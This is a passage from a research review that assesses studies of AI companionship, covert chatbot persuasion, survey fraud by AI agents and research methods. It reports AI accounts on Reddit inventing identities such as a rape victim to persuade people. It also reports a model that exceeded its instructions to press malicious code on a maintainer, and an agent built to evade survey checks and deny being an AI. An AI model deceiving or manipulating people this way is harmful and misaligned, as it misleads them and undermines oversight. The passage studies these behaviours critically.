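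Because the panel followed people for a year without assigning chatbot use, it could measure changes that a four-week trial could not. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to use them more for companionship a year later and to disclose more about themselves to them. Of the 439 people who returned for the follow-up, 108 had stopped using chatbots.

The link with wellbeing is harder to interpret. Intensive use at the first survey did not directly predict wellbeing a year later, after adjustment for initial wellbeing and later use (*p* = 0.51). The indirect association, through people who were still heavy users at the second survey, was small (−0.03 SD). Zhang and colleagues suggest that chatbots lower wellbeing by displacing time with other people. But they measured in-person contact only in the second survey, at the same time as later use and wellbeing, so people could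 just as well have lost touch with friends, felt worse, and then turned to a chatbot.

Adjusting for wellbeing a year earlier doesn't account for events that happen after the first survey. Two users may be equally happy at that survey, but one of them gets divorced six months later. She may then use a companion chatbot more than the other user and be less happy, even if the chatbot is making her feel better than she otherwise would.

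Dropout also makes simple before-and-after comparisons misleading. Average life satisfaction fell from 4.99 in the first survey to 4.41 in the second, or 0.35 SD, but people with lower wellbeing were more likely to return. With other characteristics equal, the reported coefficient of −0.32 and the 37 percent return rate imply that those who returned had started roughly 0.2 SD (0.32 × 0.63) below the full sample. If the first average covers all 1,182 people, about half of the fall could come from the change in who answered. Zhang and colleagues correct statistically for selective dropout in their main models, but the correction can't account for reasons for dropping out that they did not measure.

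More frequent surveys can help establish which change came first. Folk and Dunn's *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries four times over a year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. Increased social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness later, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. A broader and more stable measure of social connection showed a clear relationship only in the other direction, as less connected people later used chatbots more.

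The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier. Both could be true. Folk told 404 Media that the two effects were small and similar in size on the question about isolation, and warned that other changes in people's lives could be causing both.

### Taking AI away from people who use it

Researchers who can't assign people a year of habitual chatbot use can instead ask habitual users to stop. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days or for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services and checked for ChatGPT use on other devices. Everyone in the trial had already chosen to use AI, so the design avoids both self-selection and the novelty of a new chatbot.

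Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group (*p* = 0.028), and those participants reported more contact with other people. Emotional state and general wellbeing did not differ between groups. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help instead.

Participants knew what they were giving up, and many had probably heard that less screen time makes people more sociable. Giving up AI may also have a novelty effect. But the difference in daily social contact grew over the two weeks, whereas a novelty effect would probably have shrunk. A general wish to report improvement should have raised the mood ratings too.

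In the two-week group, 86 percent of participants completed the final survey, compared with 74 percent in the one-day group. The difference was probably due to pay, since the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus and the one-day group only $5.71. If everyone who stayed in the one-day group would also have stayed in the two-week group, about 14 percent of those who finished the two weeks would have dropped out of the one-day group. For these people alone to produce a 0.10 SD difference, their loneliness would need to have fallen over 0.7 SD more than everyone else's. Dropout could therefore explain part of the effect, but probably not all of it.

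At the follow-up, two weeks after people were free to use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD. The two-week group said they were still using AI much less than the others (by 0.43 SD, *p* < 0.001), but among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference in time spent on ChatGPT was small and not significant (*p* = 0.80). The two-week group may have cut down on other assistants, or formed friendships that lasted after they went back to ChatGPT. They may also have overstated how much they had changed, in which case their loneliness ratings could be biased in the same way.

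The Replika trial could have missed an effect as small as 0.10 SD, and giving up an everyday assistant differs from adding a companion. Researchers could make the result more secure by paying both groups equally and asking the comparison group to give up something else for two weeks, such as online shopping. Phone records of calls and messages would show whether people really had more contact with others.

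## Persuasion that is not announced, in everyday use

A participant in a survey experiment talks to a chatbot because researchers pay her to. The researchers also choose the topic, sometimes one on which persuasion is likely to work. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, for example, picked British policies on which chatbots had already changed opinions by relatively large amounts. In everyday life, the same person could ignore the chatbot or use it only for recipes. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, an earlier paper by Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), notes that most research on AI persuasion studies attitude change under enforced exposure, where participants can't avoid the message.

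In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps. A person has to receive a message before she can accept or reject it. The average effect on a population is therefore roughly:

*average effect = share who receive the message × effect on those who receive it*

If a chatbot moves the people it argues with by 10 points, but only one user in fifty raises the topic, average opinion among its users moves by 0.2 points. Random assignment and a good comparison group make the estimate of the 10-point effect more accurate, but they don't help to estimate how many users raise the topic.

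### Eight weeks with a quietly persuasive chatbot

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a preregistered field experiment that randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group used a custom-built chatbot that, without announcing it, argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

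Eight weeks of unannounced persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 SD, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 SD. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The sample size roughly indicates how precise the smaller effect is. With three equal groups and no dropouts, the standard error of a difference between two groups would be √(2 ÷ 1,053), or about 0.044 SD. Adjusting for a first rating that correlates at 0.8 with the last would reduce it to 0.026 SD. The 95 percent interval would then run from about −0.02 to 0.09 SD. Quiet persuasion may have had no effect, but an effect more than a quarter as large as the open conversation's is unlikely. The "tenfold" gap is much less certain than either conclusion because the smaller effect is so close to zero.

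The quiet chatbot always argued against the participant's first view, as in the Hong Kong study of moral judgments. Comparing its users with those of the unmodified chatbot should control for regression to the mean, if the analysis counts movement away from the first view the same way in every group.

The open conversation also works as a check on the experiment. Attitudes shifted by 21 percentage points, which makes it unlikely that the participants were unusually stubborn or that the questions were too crude to register a change.

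### Why quiet persuasion did so little

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an open argument. This explanation attributes the gap to exposure, which could easily account for all of it. The table shows how large the effect on each exposed person would have to be to produce an average effect of 0.034 SD.

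| Share of users who discussed the policy | Effect on each of them |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.68 SD |
| 10% | 0.34 SD |
| 25% | 0.14 SD |
| 50% | 0.07 SD |
| 100% | 0.034 SD |

Quiet persuasion was nearly as powerful as open persuasion for the people it reached if about one user in ten discussed the policy, but it hardly worked if everyone did. The difference matters because people may come to ask chatbots about politics more often.

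Researchers could use chat records to distinguish between them while keeping the benefits of random assignment. The quiet chatbot behaves just like the unmodified one until someone mentions the policy, so the same kinds of people should mention it in both groups. Comparing only those people would give a fair estimate of the effect on users who received the arguments. If 10 percent of each group, or about 105 people, mentioned the policy, an effect of 0.34 SD would be roughly four times its standard error.

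The chatbot that did not announce its persuasion may also have made weaker arguments. It had to answer whatever the user asked and fit its case around the answer, whereas a chatbot in an open debate can spend the whole conversation on objections. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* gives some idea of how much concealment reduces persuasion, since every participant in its book-buying experiments was already choosing a book. Instructing the chatbot to hide its intent removed about 60 percent of its effect on sponsored choices, measured against a chatbot that did not promote anything. The same reduction would lower 0.36 SD to about 0.15, still well above 0.034.

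Concealment can also help persuasion. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people a campaign chatbot's instructions, the chatbot's effect fell by half. People who don't notice an argument have no reason to resist it, so unannounced persuasion could be weaker or stronger than open persuasion for those who receive it.

Some of the quiet chatbot's influence may have faded before the final survey. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 40 percent of the immediate effect remained after a month. If the effect decays at a steady rate and the quiet arguments were spread evenly over eight weeks, about half of their combined effect would remain at the end. The effect of the open conversation would have barely faded if the survey came straight after it. Delay could therefore explain a roughly twofold gap between the two effects, but not a tenfold one.

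Demand effects could inflate only the open conversation's result, since people can't try to please a researcher by agreeing with an argument they haven't noticed. Subtracting the average demand effect that Coles and colleagues found, 0.21 SD, would leave 0.15 SD, more than four times the effect of the unannounced persuasion. Demand effects would have to account for nine tenths of the open conversation's effect to explain the whole difference between the two.

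None of these explanations has to be large if they all apply. Suppose demand accounted for 0.06 SD of the open conversation's effect, leaving 0.30 SD. If half of the quiet effect faded, quiet arguments were 70 percent as strong, and a third of users raised the policy, the expected average would be 0.30 × 0.5 × 0.7 × ⅓, or 0.035 SD.

Kalla's comparison with the unmodified chatbot is strong evidence about how this kind of quiet persuasion affects a group of users overall. It can't show how much of the gap each of the four explanations accounts for, because the quiet and open groups differed in all four at once. The small quiet effect also does not show that the large open effect was an artefact, since people can really change their minds in conversations they would never have started.

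Two more groups would help. One could have the open conversation at the start of the eight weeks, which would show how much of its effect fades. The other could use a chatbot that brings up the policy once, without revealing its aim, so that everyone receives the message. This second group would also help in judging the risk, since someone who controlled a popular chatbot would not have to wait for users to bring up the subject.

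Even an effect of 1 percentage point could matter at a large enough scale. Among 10 million users, that would amount to 100,000 people. But the true effect could also be zero.

### The price of an audience

A campaign that doesn't control a popular chatbot has to persuade people to talk to one. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated what that costs in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They first measured how persuasive a chatbot is once people are talking to it, using two ordinary survey experiments.

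In the first study, 5,198 Americans either watched an unrelated video, watched a three-minute video of a teacher, or chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The teacher and the chatbot argued that undocumented immigrants should be eligible for the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. Participants then answered three related questions on five-point scales, and 3,412 of them answered again five weeks later.

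| | Immediate effect on the average of the three questions | Effect after five weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0.363 points | 0.206 points |
| Teacher's video | 0.349 points | 0.196 points |

The chatbot and the video were about equally persuasive both times. Half of the chatbot's users thought they were talking to a person, because it introduced itself as one, and this made no difference to its effect.

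By this measure, 57 percent of the chatbot's effect remained after five weeks. But on the question about college fees alone, the share of people who agreed was up about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points at the follow-up, so 38 percent of the increase remained. The estimate of how long persuasion lasts therefore depends on the question as well as the delay. A third of participants also missed the follow-up.

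In the second experiment, with 5,267 people and three policies, Chen and colleagues replaced the teacher with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than the advertisements, and slightly worse on the five-point scale (*p* = 0.018).

To find out how many people would talk to a chatbot voluntarily, researchers advertised one on Meta's platforms. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations in which the person typed at least one message. Of the 8,253 people who saw a second advertisement, which offered $1 for taking part, 73 (0.9%) typed at least two messages. Hiring participants through Prolific cost $2.39 per conversation, but Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States.

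Chen and colleagues then divided the cost of a conversation by the 5-point effect that remained after five weeks. On Prolific, this was $2.39 ÷ 0.05, or about $48 per additional supporter. For the unpaid Meta advertisement, it was $74. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reports that the range in the published version is $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods.

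The two figures rest on very different assumptions, so they don't by themselves show that chatbots are cheaper. Participants in the experiment had to watch the whole video, so Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of its effect would remain in a real YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14 percent and the lowest was 1 percent. The researchers used the 1 percent estimate for the advertisement but assumed that the chatbot would keep its full effect.

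The table applies each assumption to both methods, using their price of $50 per 1,000 views.

| Share of the survey effect that survives in real life | Cost per persuaded person, advertisement | Cost per persuaded person, chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 | **$48–$74** |
| 14% | $7 | $340–$530 |
| 1% | **$100** | $4,800–$7,400 |

Chen and colleagues compared the figures in bold. If an advertisement keeps much more than 2 percent of its survey effect, it is cheaper than even a chatbot that keeps all of its effect.

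Using the same percentage for both methods probably underestimates the chatbot's effect, because someone who types replies is paying attention, while someone waiting for a YouTube video may be looking elsewhere. But people recruited through Meta seemed less willing to engage than those on Prolific, so the chatbot would probably lose some of its effect too. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions favour the chatbot, so their estimate is useful as an upper limit on its cost-effectiveness, but not as a forecast. They also count someone as a "persuaded voter" if she came to agree with a policy in a survey, which may not change how she votes.

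Chatbots have since become more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports experiments with 19,145 people, in which four newer models raised agreement on the college fees question by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short video of a human advocate. If the same proportion of the effect lasts, the cost per persuaded person falls by about a third. However, a more persuasive model doesn't help with people who ignore the advertisement, as more than 99 percent of those Chen and colleagues reached on Meta did.

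### A forum where nobody knew

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an extended abstract by researchers at the University of Zurich, presents a field experiment rather than a survey. It took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes someone's mind, they can award its author a "delta". The researchers had AI-run accounts reply to people who did not know that they were talking to an AI or taking part in a study.

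According to Linch's (2026) article for the research organisation Forethought, *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, the accounts performed better than about 98 percent of real users. Some invented identities to strengthen their case. One posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor, and another as a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers abandoned the study after a backlash.

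The experiment avoids demand effects almost completely, but it is less informative about how well AI persuades people who haven't invited an argument. People who post on r/ChangeMyView choose a topic and ask strangers to argue with them, so the AI had a willing audience.

A high rank among users is also hard to convert into an effect size. Real users choose which posts to answer and may write quick replies, while an AI account can produce a long, careful reply every time. A delta does not show how much someone's opinion changed or whether the change lasted, and some people may give one out of courtesy, especially to someone who has just described being raped.

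The invented identities make the result even harder to interpret. If a reader changes her mind because a supposed trauma counsellor describes what patients have told him, she is responding sensibly to what looks like evidence, and the AI succeeds partly by lying about who it is, not only by arguing well. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, later analysed the tactics in the AI's comments. Such an analysis can show how often the AI used a tactic, but it can't establish that the tactic worked, because the AI may have used it on people who were already wavering.

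Evidence like this is valuable because people don't know that someone is trying to influence them, but hiding this from them is hard to justify, so such evidence is rare. Asking for consent would reveal the attempt, and without consent they become subjects of an experiment they might have refused. Explaining the study afterwards doesn't fully solve the problem, since they may already have repeated a false story or acted on it, for example by voting. Kalla's design is a compromise in which people agree to join a study and use its chatbot but aren't told about the persuasion. This loses some realism, but the randomised comparison group and measure of attitudes make the results much easier to interpret than a ranking on Reddit.

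### Limited reach or restrained experiments?

In experiments, AI is more persuasive than skilled humans, but few clear cases of mass persuasion by AI have appeared elsewhere. One explanation is that most people never listen. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues that getting someone's attention is much harder than persuading them. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) similarly calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion", because their participants volunteer for long conversations and may not hold their views very strongly.

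Tadepalli's best evidence comes from text messages in the 2026 US midterm elections. In one campaign, only 1.7 percent of the voters who received messages from an AI chatbot replied. Of those, 10 to 20 percent kept texting for an hour or more, which is at most 34 in every 10,000 people contacted. If every reply led to the lasting 5-point effect that Chen and colleagues measured, a million messages would add about 850 supporters. But the reply rate indicates reach better than it indicates persuasive power. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, campaigns used these systems to hear from more voters, and only sometimes to persuade them.

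Tadepalli's argument from the election results is weaker. Republicans paid for about 90 percent of the AI-generated advertising, and polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. Tadepalli infers from this that the advertising didn't work. But nobody knows how Republicans would have done without it, and a one-point benefit would be too small to detect when the polls were off by four. In addition, most of the money went to advertisements, which cannot answer a voter's objections as a chatbot can.

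The record of foreign influence operations has a similar limitation. OpenAI's first report on operations that used its tools described five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how widely such campaigns spread. The report covers only operations that OpenAI caught, and a successful one might have been better hidden, although an operation that reached millions of people would be hard to hide for long.

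Another explanation, which Linch discusses, is that experiments hold the AI back. Researchers have limited time to find the best instructions for a model, and their ethical rules forbid much of what a malicious user would try. They also publish months after collecting their data, so most results describe models that newer ones have replaced. On this view, the Reddit experiment is closer to real misuse because it was deceptive.

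To support this, Linch compares two results for GPT-4o. In OpenAI's test, paid raters placed its arguments at about the 78th percentile of human replies from r/ChangeMyView, while the live accounts reached the 98th. But the raters judged how persuasive an argument seemed, while the forum's users reported whether it had changed their minds. Chen and colleagues note that these two measures are rarely correlated. The difference in measures could therefore explain the higher ranking, even if the live experiment drew out no additional ability.

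Linch gives more weight to real-world impressions than to experiments, and places AI's overall persuasive ability somewhere between that of a median person and a median professional. Linch doesn't conclude that AI is already a powerful influence on the public. Limited reach and restrained experiments are compatible explanations, because the first concerns the share of people who receive a message and the second concerns the effect on those who do. A survey experiment could easily overestimate a chatbot's influence on an election and underestimate the influence the same model could have on someone already talking to it.

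Reach matters much less when the target has to read the message. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), an overview by the UK's AI Security Institute, lists state-linked groups that used AI to build false identities and get hired by Western companies. It also describes a model that went beyond its instructions during a cybersecurity test and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Recruiters and maintainers read messages from strangers as part of their work, so a low reply rate among voters offers little reassurance about these cases. AISI cautions that such examples don't show how effective AI influence is.

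## Preregistration, sample size and who takes part

Researchers can reach false conclusions by deciding what to report after they see the results, even with a good comparison group and a delayed follow-up. Suppose a chatbot has no effect, and a researcher compares its users with a control group on trust, political attitudes, mood and loneliness. Each comparison has a 5 percent chance of looking statistically significant by luck. If the four outcomes are unrelated, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19 percent. If she tests men and women separately, she makes eight comparisons, and the chance rises to 34 percent. Trying several rules for excluding participants raises it further.

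To preregister a study, a researcher files a dated public plan before collecting data. The plan names one main outcome, the rule for excluding people and any subgroups she will examine. Because she can't change the planned test after seeing the results, its chance of a false positive stays at 5 percent. She can still report unplanned analyses, as Costello and colleagues did in *Just the Facts*, but readers can tell that they were unplanned.

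In chatbot studies, researchers also choose the instructions given to the model. A researcher who tries five sets of instructions and reports the most persuasive one is partly selecting for luck. Wardle and colleagues recommend that plans also fix the wording of the instructions and the method for analysing the conversations. They point out that in the 2024 conspiracy study, the chatbot produced 1.4 million words from one short paragraph of instructions. Trying out instructions beforehand does no harm if the researcher tests the chosen ones on new participants.

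Preregistration does not fix a bad design. A researcher can preregister a before-and-after comparison without a control group, follow the plan exactly, and still mistake regression to the mean for persuasion. Preregistration doesn't make the hypothesis harder for participants to guess or a new chatbot less novel. A preregistered plan can also include a comparison group that does nothing, or a question that isn't worth asking. Besancon, Nosek and colleagues, writing about research on data visualisation, warn that people can preregister low-quality studies, so treating preregistration as a cure-all could do harm.

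### Reading a paper against its plan

It's worth first checking when the plan was filed, because a plan filed after the researchers have seen the data protects against nothing. The next step is to compare the plan with the paper, as in this invented example.

| | Plan | Published paper | Why the change matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main outcome | Trust after one week | Trust right after the chat | The effect may have faded within the week |
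| Sample | 400 people | 310 people | The researchers may have stopped when the result became significant |
| Exclusions | People who fail both attention checks | People who fail either check | The stricter rule may have produced the result |
| Analysis | Chatbot group against comparison group | Change within the chatbot group | The result now includes regression to the mean |
| Subgroups | None | Larger effect in people under 35 | This may be one of many subgroups the researchers tried |

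Any of these changes could have a good reason. For example, the money may have run out after 310 people had taken part. The most important check is whether the paper also reports the result of the planned analysis. If trust was still higher after a week, the switch to the immediate rating is harmless. If the one-week result is missing, a reader has reason to suspect that it was disappointing.

Some preregistered plans are too vague to check. "The chatbot will improve attitudes" doesn't specify a scale, a time or a comparison, so almost any positive result would fit it.

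Few people compare papers with their registrations, because it takes a long time. Cummins, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *RegCheck*, cite a survey of reviewers for medical journals in which only 34.3 percent had looked at a trial's registration in the previous two years. Their software lets the user choose which items to compare, finds the relevant passages in both documents, and uses a language model to judge whether they agree. Cummins and colleagues prefer this to asking a chatbot, because small changes in a request can greatly change the answer. In one classification task, adding or removing a colon in the required format changed models' accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. They are still evaluating the tool, so for now it is safer to use it for finding passages than for deciding whether they match.

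### How often researchers keep to their plans

Preregistration used to be very rare in research on how people use computers. *Apéritif*, a 2022 paper, found that 1.11 percent of papers from four years of CHI, a leading conference in the field, had preregistered studies. The total includes papers with no experiment to preregister, and the data predate ChatGPT. *Embracing Transparency* (2024) reports interviews with 18 early-career researchers in the field. One said that preregistration wasn't common, and another believed that researchers couldn't change their methods after preregistering.

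Preregistration is probably much more common in research on AI persuasion. For example, Kalla's eight-week experiment and the main outcomes in the election experiments by Lin and colleagues were preregistered. But these are prominent studies, and smaller ones may well differ.

The best evidence on whether researchers follow their plans comes from other fields. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked 27 studies with a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. Only two followed their plans completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed every change, 15 disclosed some, and nine disclosed none. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that 28 percent of papers (only four) either kept to the plan or disclosed every change.

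*Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (2024) reports that about three quarters of preregistered studies, averaged over five fields, deviate from their plan at least once. It argues that a plan researchers feel free to adjust cannot guarantee a 5 percent error rate, since they might have adjusted it differently if the data had come out differently. This is correct, and it is a reason not to trust a study just because it is labeled preregistered. A plan is still useful, though, because it lets readers see that the analysis changed and ask for the original one.

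### Why small studies exaggerate

A small study can follow its plan exactly and still give an inflated estimate. Suppose 53 people, the number in the Hong Kong study of moral judgments, each experience both a persuasive and a neutral chatbot. The researcher calculates the difference between the two for each person. If the true average difference is 0.1 SD, the standard error is 1 ÷ √53, or 0.137 SD, and an estimate has to be about twice that to reach significance:

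*smallest significant estimate = 1.96 × 0.137 ≈ 0.27 SD*

The true effect of 0.1 SD is well below this threshold, so the study can reach significance only if it overestimates the effect. If journals publish only significant results, the published estimate will be at least 2.7 times too large. The table shows results for larger samples with the same true effect.

| People | Smallest significant estimate | Chance of a significant result | Average size of significant estimates |
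|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 0.27 SD | 11% | 0.33 SD |
| 200 | 0.14 SD | 29% | 0.18 SD |
| 800 | 0.07 SD | 81% | 0.11 SD |

With 53 people, about 3 percent of the significant results would even point in the wrong direction.

This calculation assumes that chance errors follow a normal distribution, that the researcher runs one test, and that non-significant results are never published. A more exact test for small samples raises the threshold slightly, to 0.28 SD. SD here refers to the spread of the differences between conditions, which is usually smaller than the spread of the ratings. If the ratings in the two conditions correlate at 0.8 and have an SD of 25 points, the true effect is 1.6 points and the threshold is 4.3 points.

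The most important assumption is the size of the true effect. If it were 0.5 SD, a study of 53 people would nearly always detect it, and the significant estimates would be only about 3 percent too large on average. A small study can therefore be adequate when the effect is large, but nobody knows the true effect beforehand, and the small study's own estimate is a poor guide to it.

Preregistration helps only indirectly with publication bias, by leaving a public record of studies that were never published. Registered Reports go further because the journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish before anyone knows the results.

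A small study is also more likely to detect before-and-after changes than differences between groups. *Bloom* (2025), a study of an AI system for changing people's behaviour, had 54 participants. With the usual 80 percent power, it could detect a change within people of 0.39 SD, but a difference between conditions had to be at least 0.78 SD. It found improvements over time of 0.59 to 0.75 SD and only small differences between conditions, some of them negative. *Bloom* reports that it was underpowered for the comparison between conditions. That comparison removes the effects of regression to the mean and outside events, which changes over time can include, so a study of this size will tend to find the changes that are hardest to interpret.

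Many evaluations are smaller still. *SPHERE* (2025) reviewed 39 papers evaluating systems in which people work with AI, and only five had more than 30 participants. Collins (2025), in *Why I don’t trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, compares the field to psychology before the mid-2010s, when small samples and barely significant results were common. The comparison seems fair for studies this small, but it is much less fair for the large persuasion experiments, where chance error is usually a smaller problem than the confounds that a larger sample cannot reduce.

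### Who takes part

Most large experiments recruit through online panels, whose members are paid to take surveys and are familiar with research. Someone who has taken part in hundreds of studies may recognise a cover story or an attention check.

Panel members may have argued with a research chatbot before. The two survey experiments by Chen and colleagues together had 10,465 participants, equal to nearly a tenth of Prolific's active American users. Experienced participants should be less affected by novelty but better at guessing the hypothesis. Researchers could ask participants whether they have taken part in a similar study and compare the effects on those who have and those who haven't.

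Some participants are not who they say they are. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman found social networks where people share tips for getting into paid surveys, and Facebook posts offering Mechanical Turk worker identities for sale. Litman concluded that many apparent bots were people in other countries who spoke little or no English. Such people could not follow a chatbot's argument, so including them would make the argument look less persuasive.

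Researchers try to remove these participants with quality checks, which can exclude most of the people they recruited. Suppose 1,000 people enrol, 400 pass every check, and the chatbot moves those 400 by 10 points. That estimate is right if the other 600 were fraudulent, but if they were real people who were merely distracted, the average effect on everyone could be as low as 4 points. Distracted people are common outside experiments too, so the paper should report how many people failed each check and the result with them included.

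A check before random assignment changes who the result applies to but leaves the groups comparable. A check after the conversation can remove different kinds of people from each group, which has the same consequences as attrition.

### Answers written by AI

A newer worry is that some participants are AI programs. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that completes surveys as an invented person. It keeps track of its earlier answers, pauses for a realistic reading time, and types one key at a time with plausible mistakes. It passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 standard attention checks. When instructed to type 17 if it was human or the first five digits of pi if it was a language model, it typed 17 every time.

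The agent could also work out a researcher's hypothesis and give answers that supported it. Westwood describes this as a synthetic form of experimental demand. Suppose 5 percent of the participants in a persuasion study are agents, and the chatbot moves real people by 10 points. If the agents never change their ratings, the measured effect is 9.5 points. If the agents in the persuasion group each move 40 points in the expected direction, it is 11.5. Both estimates are close to the true effect, but if the true effect were 1 point, the same 40-point shifts would raise the estimate to about 3.

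Westwood showed that such an agent can be built, but did not show that many are in use. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that researchers should distinguish between people who get help from AI, agents that complete a survey after a person gives them the link, and agents that run their own panel accounts. The last kind would have to build a credible history and get past the panel's identity checks, which Westwood did not test. The distinction is sound, though one of the reply's authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

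Later studies have found few agents on most panels. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tested 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms. Agents made up 11 to 16 percent of respondents on Mechanical Turk and at most 1 percent everywhere else. Those detected looked more like old-fashioned bots than language models. Differences in the quality of human answers between types of platform mattered several times more than agents did. Prolific funded the study and made the detection tool (Retraction Watch, *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, 2026), so an independent check is valuable.

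Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, gave 12 detection tests to AI agents, to people on seven platforms, and to 211 people who took the survey in person. The in-person group was important because some tests turned out to be hard for humans. The five best tests included typing patterns, instructions in transparent text that only software would read, and questions that an AI can answer but most people can't.

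| Who took the survey | Failed at least one of the five best tests |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Five other platforms | 8.6–19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk | 41.0% |
| Commercial AI agents with simple instructions | 100% |

The figure for Prolific did not differ significantly from that for people tested in person. The 41 percent for Mechanical Turk is far above the other study's 11 to 16 percent, perhaps because people who paste in text can fail the typing test too. Mechanical Turk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, so it will matter less in future.

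Zhang and colleagues also asked independent experts to build agents that could avoid detection. The tests caught all six agents whose designers had not seen the tests. An agent whose designer knew every test was never caught, but it needed 22.5 minutes and $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1. Large-scale fraud is therefore unprofitable for now, but the cost of running AI is falling quickly. The expense also would not stop someone who wanted to distort a particular poll.

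People who use AI to help with their answers are harder to detect and probably more common. In a pilot study on Prolific, *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* found that 45 percent of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open-ended question, though not all of them were necessarily using AI. AI-written answers could be a particular problem for studies in which a chatbot responds to a participant's own reasons for a belief. If another AI wrote those reasons, the chatbot will refute arguments that the participant never relied on, and the study will underestimate how persuasive the chatbot can be. Researchers could apply the typing test to the chat window, where participants write far more than in an ordinary survey.

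### Pooling seven studies

A meta-analysis reduces chance error by combining the results of several studies. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders from seven studies with 17,422 participants. AI and humans were about equally persuasive on average, with a difference of 0.02 SD in the AI's favour (95 percent interval −0.05 to 0.09).

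The results varied widely, and Hölbling and colleagues estimate that 76 percent of the variation was not due to chance. If the 12 comparisons were about equally precise, the pooled interval implies that a new study could plausibly find an effect anywhere from a 0.2 SD advantage for humans to a 0.3 SD advantage for AI. Some comparisons used short messages written by GPT-3, while others used conversations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The outcomes ranged from support for a policy to how convincing a message seemed. An average over such different studies is weak evidence about any particular system. The search also ended in May 2025, before the contest in which AI out-persuaded champion debaters.

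Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain the variation between studies by the AI model, the topic and whether the AI held a conversation. None of these factors had a significant effect alone, but together they accounted for 82 percent of the variation. This is weak evidence, because the statistical model estimated six numbers from 12 results. Hölbling and colleagues warn that the model may be fitting noise.

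One small study found an unusually large advantage for AI when it had personal information about its opponents. Hölbling and colleagues attribute the size of this advantage to the personal information. It is at least as plausible that the small sample exaggerated the effect, since personal information added less than half a point in the much larger experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

Pooling cannot remove an error that all the studies share. The average of many estimates is:

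*average estimate = average true effect + shared bias + average chance error*

Adding studies reduces sampling error but not a bias that all the studies share. Suppose ten studies each measure a true effect of 5 points plus 3 points of bias from demand effects, with a standard error of 2. A single study that finds 8 points has a 95 percent interval from about 4 to 12, which includes the true effect. The pooled estimate is also 8, but its interval is narrower, from 6.8 to 9.2, and excludes the true effect. Tests for variation between studies would not detect the bias because it is the same size in every study.

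When a study compares AI and human persuaders, demand effects may largely cancel out, because both sides are arguing for something. But the studies share other features that could bias the comparison. For example, all seven recruited from online panels, five of them from Prolific. If panel members are more persuaded by long, factual text than other people are, every study could overstate the AI's performance in the same way.

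Most of the field also relies on short-term measurement. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, the review by Noels and colleagues of work published from January 2022 to October 2025, concludes that nearly all experiments measured persuasion immediately after exposure and that longer follow-ups were rare. The review doesn't give a percentage, and it may have missed some follow-ups because it draws on only the 250 papers, out of nearly 9,000, that a search engine ranked as most relevant. But the imbalance is so large that pooling the available studies would mostly give a more precise estimate of what people say within minutes. To estimate how much persuasion lasts, a meta-analysis would need many more studies that measured the same people both immediately and months later.

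## How safety evaluations use these studies

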